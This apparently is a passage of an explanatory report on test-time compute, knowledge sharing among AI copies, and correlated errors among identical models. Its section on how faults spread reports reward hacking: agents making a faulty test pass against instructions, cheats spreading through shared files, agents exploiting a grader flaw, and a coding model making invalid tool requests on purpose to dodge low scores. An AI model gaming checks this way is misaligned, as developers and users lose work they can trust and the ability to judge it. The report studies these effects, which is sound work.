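If a check passes even one in 20 wrong answers, most of the benefit disappears here, because wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones.

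There are often good ways to check programs. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three programs per problem for 100 competition problems, then compared ways of choosing among those programs.

| Method | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 419 |
| The model judges its three programs | 376 |
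| The same, but keeping the first program if the judge chooses none | 437 |
| Choosing the program that passes most of the examples printed with the problem | 453 |
| At least one of the three is right | 457 |

Much of the judge's poor result came from its failure to name any program, which is easy to fix. The printed examples still worked better, and they cut the cost by 12 to 49%. On mathematics problems, which had no such examples, the judge picked the right answer 186 times out of 292 and a majority vote did so 182 times. That difference could be chance, and the vote cost less.

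Repeating a judgement doesn't always help. In data that Iyengar analysed, taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one added 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points on graduate-level science questions but almost nothing on competition mathematics. A judge can also do harm if it has only one attempt to assess. Discarding the software fixes that one judge rejected lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of those fixes were correct and there were no other attempts to replace them.

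Checks may also need to improve as models do. On one set of programming problems, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o.

A majority vote needs no check, but it favours whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, a vote among many attempts will almost certainly be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong, even as coverage approaches 100%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured both effects in 256 attempts by a very small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, while coverage reached 88%.

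Voting also requires answers that can match, and two copies will hardly ever write the same research plan. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on long tasks such as web research and coding. Making four attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by about half, but the agents often failed to recognise which attempt had succeeded. GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models judging their own work.

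### What a longer chain adds

A copy that thinks for longer can build on results it has already checked. If a proof has ten steps and a copy gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries. Running 1,024 separate copies, which write 10,240 steps in total, gives a 63% chance of producing a proof. A single copy that notices each wrong step, backtracks and tries again needs 20 steps on average, so it takes about twice as long as the parallel copies but uses about a five-hundredth of the compute. This only works if the copy can tell wrong steps from right ones.

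Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested whether two small models did better by continuing from their own partial solutions or by starting afresh with the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine comparisons in which the budgets matched exactly, by a median of 31 percentage points. But with a larger budget, fresh starts reached a 75% success rate in 11 of 13 cases, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved compute and seldom led to an answer the model couldn't have reached from scratch. The comparison covers only partial solutions from which the model usually went on to succeed.

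In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) made a small model continue from the opening of its own failed solutions. The longer the opening, up to 1,600 tokens, the less often the model recovered from the bad start, even when it had plenty of tokens left. Separate attempts avoid this "tunnel vision", because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

A system can also combine the two approaches. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) describes pausing 64 attempts midway, scoring them and continuing only from the best. This raised accuracy substantially and used about half the tokens. The method keeps several attempts because keeping only one risks choosing a confident mistake.

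### Inherently serial problems

Some problems may require a long chain of steps however many copies work on them. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if a network of simple logical operations can solve it without exponentially wide layers, and with a number of layers that grows far more slowly than the problem's size (as a power of its logarithm). They call every other problem inherently serial.

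One example is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under some rules, there is no known general shortcut to the thousandth row, so a computer has to work through the rows before it. Extra processors can speed up only the work within each row.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps per token. Writing out its reasoning lets the model perform more steps in sequence, but adding copies does not lengthen the sequence any one copy can complete. If a solution needs 100,000 tokens of dependent steps and every copy stops at 10,000, *p* is zero and increasing *k* does not help.

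*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compares voting with written reasoning on tasks that require many steps in order. At each turn, the researchers sampled enough answers from a model without written reasoning to use as many tokens as written reasoning would, then chose among the answers by vote. Voting improved the model's reliability only slightly, and far less than written reasoning did.

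The theory is less informative about any particular research problem. It assumes, as most theorists believe, that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. It also concerns the hardest cases of each problem, but many cases that arise in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be enough. Liu and colleagues count answering mathematical questions as inherently serial in general, but a given theorem may still have a short proof. They add that for problems that need an exponentially large search, the total amount of computation matters more than the order of the steps.

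### When longer reasoning stops helping

Most models gain from some extra reasoning. On *PetriBench* (2026), which tests how well models track changing situations, longer reasoning consistently improved accuracy, but with diminishing gains. More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that small models sometimes lost accuracy when told to keep thinking, and that dividing 16,000 tokens among parallel attempts gave about 22% more accuracy than one extended chain. The agents Li and colleagues tested also levelled off or got worse when made to continue, sometimes abandoning correct answers they had found earlier.

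Direct comparisons with equal budgets have reached opposite conclusions. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared voting among separate attempts with letting the model read and improve its earlier attempts in sequence. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens. The sequential method won 43 of 45 comparisons. Its largest lead came with six attempts, when Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 30.0% using separate attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that separate attempts did better for the same number of solutions, apparently because a model that has seen its earlier answers explores less.

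The length of each attempt probably explains much of the disagreement. A hard competition problem can take more than 4,096 tokens, so many of the separate attempts may have run out of tokens, while the sequence could carry unfinished work forward. Wen and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, more tokens hardly helped a single chain, and voting among several chains did better with the same total number of tokens. It therefore seems best to give each attempt enough tokens to finish and use the rest for more attempts.

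A better model can be worth more than either method. Yang and colleagues recorded these results on 60 mathematics problems:

| Model and method | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 77% | $0.051 |
| The same, criticising and revising its answer | 80% | $0.096 |
| The same, judging three answers | 87% | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95% | $0.103 |

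Flash solved six more problems with three answers, which could be chance. On tasks that involved operating apps, reviewing its work every two steps reduced Flash's successes from 78 to 55 out of 160.

Levelling off also happens over hours of work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents running Qwen3.8-27B a machine-learning task with an automatic score. The average was 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Their formula shows when a longer attempt is worth its cost. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts will score roughly

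*μ + σ × √(2 ln N)*

Doubling the length of the attempts halves the number a laboratory can run on the same budget. Going from 100 attempts to 50 lowers the expected best score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so longer attempts improve the best score only if they raise the average by more than that. Wang and colleagues calculated that the average on the machine-learning task would have had to rise by about 3.4 points, nearly five times the actual gain. Small teams that shared notes did better than either many short attempts or fewer long ones.

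### One budget divided both ways

A laboratory with 100 million tokens for one hard problem could make 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each or 100 attempts of 1 million tokens each. The success rates below are invented, and the last two columns assume that every answer can be checked without error.

| Type of problem | Success rate, short attempt | Success rate, long attempt | At least one success in 1,000 short | In 100 long |
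|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has several short solutions | 0.1% | 0.3% | 63% | 26% |
| Rewards longer thought in proportion | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| Needs more than 100,000 tokens of dependent steps | 0 | 5% | 0 | 99% |

When success is rare and answers can be checked, an attempt that thinks ten times as long has to be about ten times as likely to succeed to match ten short attempts. Short attempts run in parallel also finish in a tenth of the time. Without a check, the laboratory has to submit an answer without knowing whether it is right, so the success rate of a single attempt matters most. Long attempts are then better even in the first row, though they are right only 0.3% of the time.

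Most laboratories have more than one problem to solve. If a short attempt solves an ordinary problem 90% of the time, and a long attempt uses ten times as much compute to solve it 99% of the time, the same compute solves about 900 problems with short attempts or 99 with long ones. Many copies that think briefly are therefore better for ordinary work, and also for hard problems that have short solutions and a reliable check. Longer thought is better for work whose steps depend on one another or whose results are hard to check.

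### Abundant ordinary labour and scarce superhuman labour

Around the end of 2024, Greenblatt applied this trade-off to the first AI that outperforms the best human experts. He pointed out that if developers first reached that level by making a model think at enormous length, they might have far fewer AI workers than Davidson and Karnofsky had estimated.

He supposed that in about three years a developer would have compute worth $15 million an hour. If a top expert costs $300 an hour and an equally good AI costs ten times as much, the developer can run 5,000 copies. The copies work about four times as many hours as people, so they do the work of about 20,000 experts. OpenAI may have reached that budget sooner than he supposed. If its fleet grew as Epoch AI expected, it would have about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which would cost roughly $14 million an hour at 2024 rental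 prices.

Greenblatt expected the shortage to be brief, perhaps three months or less. GPT-4o mini came out about a year and a half after GPT-4, with roughly similar ability at about a hundredth of the cost, so the cost of that ability fell about 20-fold a year. If AI researchers raised that rate to 50-fold, the same budget would pay for a million expert equivalents after a year.

By then, the developer could still spend as much on each copy as it did at first. That amount once bought expert-level work, so it should now buy something better. The developer could run a great many expert-level copies alongside a few superhuman ones that cost far more to run. The superhuman copies might choose experiments for the expert-level copies to carry out. Before costs fall, running expert-level copies might not be worthwhile at all, because cheaper, less able copies could get more done on the same chips.

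Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that heavy use of inference would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. Both arguments depend on whether extra thinking makes a model more capable. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an AI might spend more. If it spends ten times as much on a task that takes a person ten times as long, it is no more expensive relative to people. It might instead spend more on the same task to do something it otherwise couldn't. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 did not come from this second kind of spending. A likely exception is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances made productive use of far more compute relative to the cost of human work.

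## How copies share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains from what the others saw. He thinks this is much better than the way people share knowledge. Someone who has spent years learning a trade can pass it on only by talking, writing and demonstrating, and the learner still has to practise. Brains can't combine what they learn as the copies do, because what each brain knows depends on the quirks of its own physical structure.

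Hinton has put copies' advantage over people in sharing knowledge at "millions of times", according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, and at billions of times in a later lecture. Stellar Moments' *Hinton living with alien beings*, an unofficial summary of that later lecture, puts a sentence at roughly 100 bits. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits. At 100 bits per sentence, that is as much as ten billion sentences. But these figures compare amounts of data. A trillion-bit update might contain only one useful lesson, and a lesson such as "clear the cache before running the tests" fits in a sentence.

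Sending the weights is certainly fast. If each of a trillion weights takes one byte, the model is one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second needs

*8,000 ÷ 400 = 20 seconds*

If 440 copies share each set of weights, as in Dean's example, a million copies need about 2,300 sets. Updating the sets one after another over a single link, at 20 seconds each, would take nearly 13 hours. If every group of chips that has the new weights passes them on to another group, the number of updated sets doubles every 20 seconds, and all the copies have the new weights within four minutes.

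None of this includes the time needed to learn the skill. If one copy needs three months of experiments to learn how to stabilize a new kind of training run, sending its weights to the other copies saves them from repeating the experiments, but no copy has the skill until those three months are over.

### Six channels

Copies can share a skill in at least six ways, and weights are involved in only some of them.

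| Channel | What moves | Time | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | All the updated weights | Seconds or minutes, plus testing | Stored working memory, sometimes old skills |
| Pooling training signals | Proposed weight changes | Seconds per round, over many rounds | Rare lessons |
| Distillation | A teacher's predictions | A further training run | Some of each specialist's skill |
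| Merging | Separately trained weights | One pass of arithmetic | A third or more of the specialists' gains |
| Cloning a context | Everything one copy has read and written | About a second | None at first |
| Notes and skill files | Text | Under a second to read | Whatever the writer leaves out |

**Replacing the model.** Developers constantly replace the model during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the scores determine how its weights change. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sent a trillion-weight model from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in about 1.2 seconds, because every training chip sent its own part directly. Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds. Preparing the weights can take longer than moving them. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), sending 260 gigabytes over the network took 0.7 seconds, but the whole update took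 15 to 18 seconds, during which the copies stopped writing. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system whose chips spent up to 27% of their time waiting for new weights.

New weights also make a copy's stored intermediate results out of date. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears these results at every update, so a copy partway through a long project keeps its text but must reprocess it.

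**Pooling training signals.** This is the channel Hinton has in mind. Each copy works out how it would change the weights after seeing its own data, and then

*new weights = old weights + average of the proposed changes*

Averaging the copies' proposals works well when many copies see examples of the same thing, because their random errors cancel. It works badly when only one copy in a million has learned something, because that copy's proposal counts for a millionth of the average.

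In **distillation**, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. In the version that several developers used in 2026, the student attempts a task, a specialist model for that subject assigns probabilities to the tokens the student might have written at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two specialists this way, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. The specialists can train separately, and a single model then does the work of all of them. But learning from new teachers can make the student lose some of what it already knew. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA dealt with this in its Nemotron 3 Ultra model by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for subjects that no specialist covered.

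**Merging** the specialists' weights, for example by averaging them, avoids the extra training but keeps less of the skill. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a merge closed 67% of the gap between the original model and its specialists. In another project, a simple average of text specialists closed less than half. If the original model scores 40 on a test and the specialist 70, the first merge would score about 60 and the second below 55. Developers can also start distillation from the merged model.

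**Cloning a context.** If one copy has spent a day reading a codebase, a developer can duplicate its working memory and start a hundred copies from that point. At Dean's figure of 25 gigabytes per copy, sending each clone over a 400-gigabit link takes half a second. Licker and colleagues had one machine process 128,000 tokens and another continue from the results. Processing took 16.7 seconds, and the transfer added about 0.3 seconds. The clones inherit everything the original learned, including its mistakes, but they need the same weights. They can't average their memories afterwards, so each clone has to read what the others learn next.

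Copies can share what they learn through notes and skill files. A skill file is a set of instructions that a copy reads before it starts a task. The model in Licker and colleagues' tests processed 4,000 tokens in 0.2 seconds, so reading a long file takes a copy almost no time. Different models can also use the same text, and people can check it. But text can't always convey skills that the writer can't put into words. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, adds an example from programming, where notes should work best. The coding agent Claude Code would often undo an optimization that it and Patel had worked hard on, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

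### One worker with a million jobs

Patel expects that once models can learn on the job, copies spread across the economy will pool their experience, so that one AI will in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks it might then become a superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms. His earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes a hypothetical company run by a central AI that sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. He was only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

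In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt quantified this argument, which he credits to Hinton. He estimated that by 2030 a developer could run at least a million copies of a model in parallel, each learning at human speed, which would give the model about 2,500 years of human experience every day.

That figure measures how much the copies see, but they learn less because much of it repeats. If a million copies all meet the same bug, they learn only one lesson from it. Updates also have to happen in sequence. At 380 words a minute around the clock, a million copies would write about 730 billion tokens a day. Merrill and colleagues measured a useful limit of 17 million tokens per batch in a small model. At that batch size, a day's output would require 43,000 updates, or one every two seconds. Steinhardt thought very large batches would lose little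 efficiency, and noisy data does make larger batches worthwhile. Even so, the millionth copy would probably add far less than the first.

Pooling results is most valuable for finding small improvements to common tasks. Suppose a new way of fixing bugs succeeds 51% of the time and the old way 50%. Reliably detecting the difference takes about 40,000 attempts with each. One person making an attempt a day would need more than two centuries, while a million copies could make all the attempts at once. But a laboratory may choose a research direction only once a year and not know for several years whether the choice was good, so a million copies would have only one result to learn from.

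Even frequent tasks often have unclear results. Users seldom give a score, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out; they describe an error or ask for something else. When a run clearly fails, it may still be hard to tell which step caused the failure. *Composer 2.5*, a post by the coding-tool company Cursor, calls this an increasingly difficult problem because a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

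Forgetting is another difficulty, because the same weights serve many skills and adjusting them for a new job can make a model worse at an old one. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. The models had to learn 25 product configurations over five years without getting worse at the earlier ones. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as training only on the new data. So developers can reduce forgetting, at least for related tasks in a narrow field. Distillation has combined a dozen broad specialists. Both cases cover far less than a million jobs, some of which will need opposite habits. For example, a copy that learns to be brief from working with engineers may become worse at writing for patients.

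Privacy may matter more than either. If a copy works on one company's unreleased drug and its weight changes go to every other copy, a competitor's copy might use or reveal what it learned. The developer can promise not to train on a customer's work, or keep a separate version for each customer, but then what copies learn from one customer doesn't reach the copies working for others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still counts sharing knowledge across copies as a key advantage, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Copies that all work for one AI developer avoid most of the privacy problem, so pooled learning is more plausible for AI research than for the whole economy.

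The largest disagreement is about how soon models will learn well from few examples. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. An *AI 2027* author gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI researchers to speed up the work. Greenblatt replied to Patel that reinforcement learning could already resemble human learning on the job. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree. He also warned that the rapid change Patel expects could be slower if learning from few examples takes a lot of compute.

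Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* answers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job. It predicts that AI researchers will invent an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and that developers could then gather the data in a few months. The prediction may be right, but it assumes that AI is already superb at AI research, so it can't explain how the copies would get that good.

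### How far deployed models learned in 2026

Most deployed models still didn't learn from their work. *Position* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a system extensively and then holding it fixed. But researchers had working alternatives. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports a method that improved a model using real conversations without making it worse at other things. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that trains on an agent's runs as they happen and loads the new weights into the running service.

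Cursor went furthest in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes updating the company's coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new version before releasing it. The updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than its predecessor's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

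These gains are real but small for so much experience, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that it takes large batches to see progress. Composer also had an unusually good supply of feedback, since users generally reacted within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks. Most other agents in 2026 learned on the job by keeping notes.

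### How faults spread

The channels that spread skills also spread bad habits. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so when Composer was likely to fail, it learned to make invalid requests on purpose to avoid a low score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Because these habits were in the weights, every copy running that version had them. Cursor fixed both by changing how it scored the model.

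A fault can also spread without any change to the weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program could never pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

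When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The text the agents had passed on contained code that beat the faulty test and a label suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid tested the two separately. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. The code also had an effect. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The label could work even without an example. Of 68 agents that worked alone and had no cheat to look at, 30 cheated after reading that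 code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and did not get that sentence.

The habit of cheating also carried over through the context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, which lose bad habits as well as good ones, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

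Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. When the file showed one cheater without any label, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. If the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how easily cheating spreads than of how often it starts. But agents doing research can also start cheating unprompted. Import AI (2026) quotes a DeepMind case study of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

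Deleting a bad entry from a shared file, or starting new sessions without it, should stop this kind of fault. The fault becomes harder to remove if the developer trains on the agents' work. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter training data cause lasting harm. But if a system updates its weights every five hours and counts an accepted cheat as a success, training could spread the cheat to every copy the same day.

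## Shared errors and repeated ideas among identical copies

Identical copies can make the same mistake without communicating, and may keep proposing the same ideas, because they all start with the same weights. If a thousand copies check a proof and all miss the same gap, the developer ends up confident in a flawed proof. If they all propose the same good experiment, it is still worth running, but 999 of the proposals are wasted.

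### Varied wording, same judgement

A copy picks each token partly at random, so two copies given the same question will write different answers. But both copies use the same weights to calculate the probabilities they pick from. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a certain chip uses 7 kilowatts, when it actually uses 0.7. If thirty copies estimated a data centre's electricity use, they might word their calculations differently, but nearly all of their answers would be about ten times too high.

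Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much a model's errors repeat across its answers to the same question. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If each model had been as likely to guess too high as too low on every question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79%.

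The random part of the copies' errors cancelled out, but it was very small. Most of the error came from the model's underlying answer to each question, which every copy shared. These were mostly small models with extended reasoning turned off, so the correlation may differ for leading models.

### The effective number of estimates

Suppose *N* copies each estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions and have variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is *N*σ² plus ρσ² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of copies. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

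*σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N*

The average of *M* independent estimates would have variance σ² ÷ *M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

*M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
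| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the copies' errors have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent estimators never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however many copies there are. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies average out error about as well as 3.3 independent estimators. The typical error of their average is 45% smaller than a single copy's, compared with 97% smaller for a thousand independent estimators.

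The formula assumes that all copies are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that each estimate gets the same weight. It also leaves out any bias that affects every question in the same way. If a model's estimates are always 20% too high, the average estimate from a million copies will also be 20% too high.

It works less well for votes. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) explains that it treats answers only as right or wrong, so it fits best when all the wrong copies give the same answer. When the wrong answers are scattered, as in the earlier voting example, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

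### When one success is enough

The formula does not apply to a search in which only one copy needs to succeed and a reliable test can identify the success. The outcome then depends on whether any copy can solve the problem, which the correlation does not measure.

Suppose two models each solve 10% of problems on a single attempt. The first has a 20% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. The second has a 30% chance on a fifth of the problems and a 5% chance on the rest. The correlation between two attempts is 0.11 for both models, so the formula gives both the same effective number, at most about nine. But with a hundred copies, the first model solves half the problems and the second solves over 99%.

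In a further study of estimation questions, extra copies did much more to produce at least one good answer than to improve the average. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that a single answer was within a factor of ten of the truth 31.6% of the time. Averaging thirty answers raised this only to 33.4%, even though at least one of the thirty was that close on 57.3% of the questions.

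Problems that no copy can solve limit what a search can achieve. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, reports that mixtures of models have the same limit. In open-ended mathematics and coding, the share of problems that every model failed was 2.5 to 8.3 times what pairwise correlations between the models implied.

### Errors shared by different models

Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did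 pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with other developers' models in its group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models, after allowing for agreement by chance. This trend is harder to explain by tempting wrong answers, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

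*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. A method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave nearly the same number. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

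Across three such datasets, Kohli found 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes for the models and 4.0 to 5.8 for people, whose votes were also not fully independent. The comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of the 100 people made would count as the right answer.

### Repeated research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes a system that generated 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates of an earlier idea, and new ideas became rarer as the system generated more. Expert reviewers still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

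In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported similar repetition in other open-ended writing. They asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

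*Artificial Hivemind* used only answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these are bound to differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question. Some repetition remains, because the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

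The same criticism applies to the count of 200 ideas, which also relied on a similarity score of 0.8 to identify duplicates, though with a different scoring model. Some of the 3,800 rejected ideas may have been different proposals worded similarly.

Studies of newer models in 2026 avoided this problem by classifying what each idea proposes. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier works that had probably led to each one. They gave those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

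The models were instructed to look for gaps across the papers, which may have caused part of this difference. The human ideas had also passed peer review, which may filter out simple combinations. Still, this comparison is the relevant one for a workforce of copies, because the human ideas came from thousands of different teams, while each model's ideas came from a single set of weights.

An agent can also repeat itself when it does research and sees the results. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly edit the code for training or prompting a small model, keeping each edit that improved a test score. Over 500 rounds, the edits looked as varied as ever, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. By round 300, the gains on the score the agent was optimizing were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests, which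 means that many of the repeated changes exploited quirks of that score rather than improving the model more generally.

*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) reports the same tendency in most of the six leading models tested over 100 rounds, but Kimi K3 kept trying new combinations of settings. Models that explored more new directions tended to get better results, though six models are too few to establish the link.

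### Whether diversity can beat ability

A well-known theorem, published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004 in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, suggests that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. In their simulations, solvers search a ring of points, each with a value, for the highest one. Each solver can check only the points at certain distances ahead, and it stops when none of those points has a higher value. The next solver continues from there. The best individuals tend to check similar distances, so they get stuck in the same places, and a randomly chosen group often does better.

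The theorem assumes that even the best solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer, and that whenever a solver does, another in the pool can improve on its answer. A large enough random group will then include every kind of solver needed to reach the best answer. A group of the top performers from a large enough pool will instead consist of copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck in the same places.

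The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's assumptions practically contain its conclusion. It compares a group that has every useful method with a group that has only one, so it shows little about real teams of people.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as an argument about hiring, since a university that appoints its ten best candidates doesn't get ten copies of one person. The objection is weaker for AI, because a developer that runs only its best model does get identical copies. But the theorem's other assumptions are still doubtful for AI, particularly the assumption that solvers always recognize a better answer when they see one.

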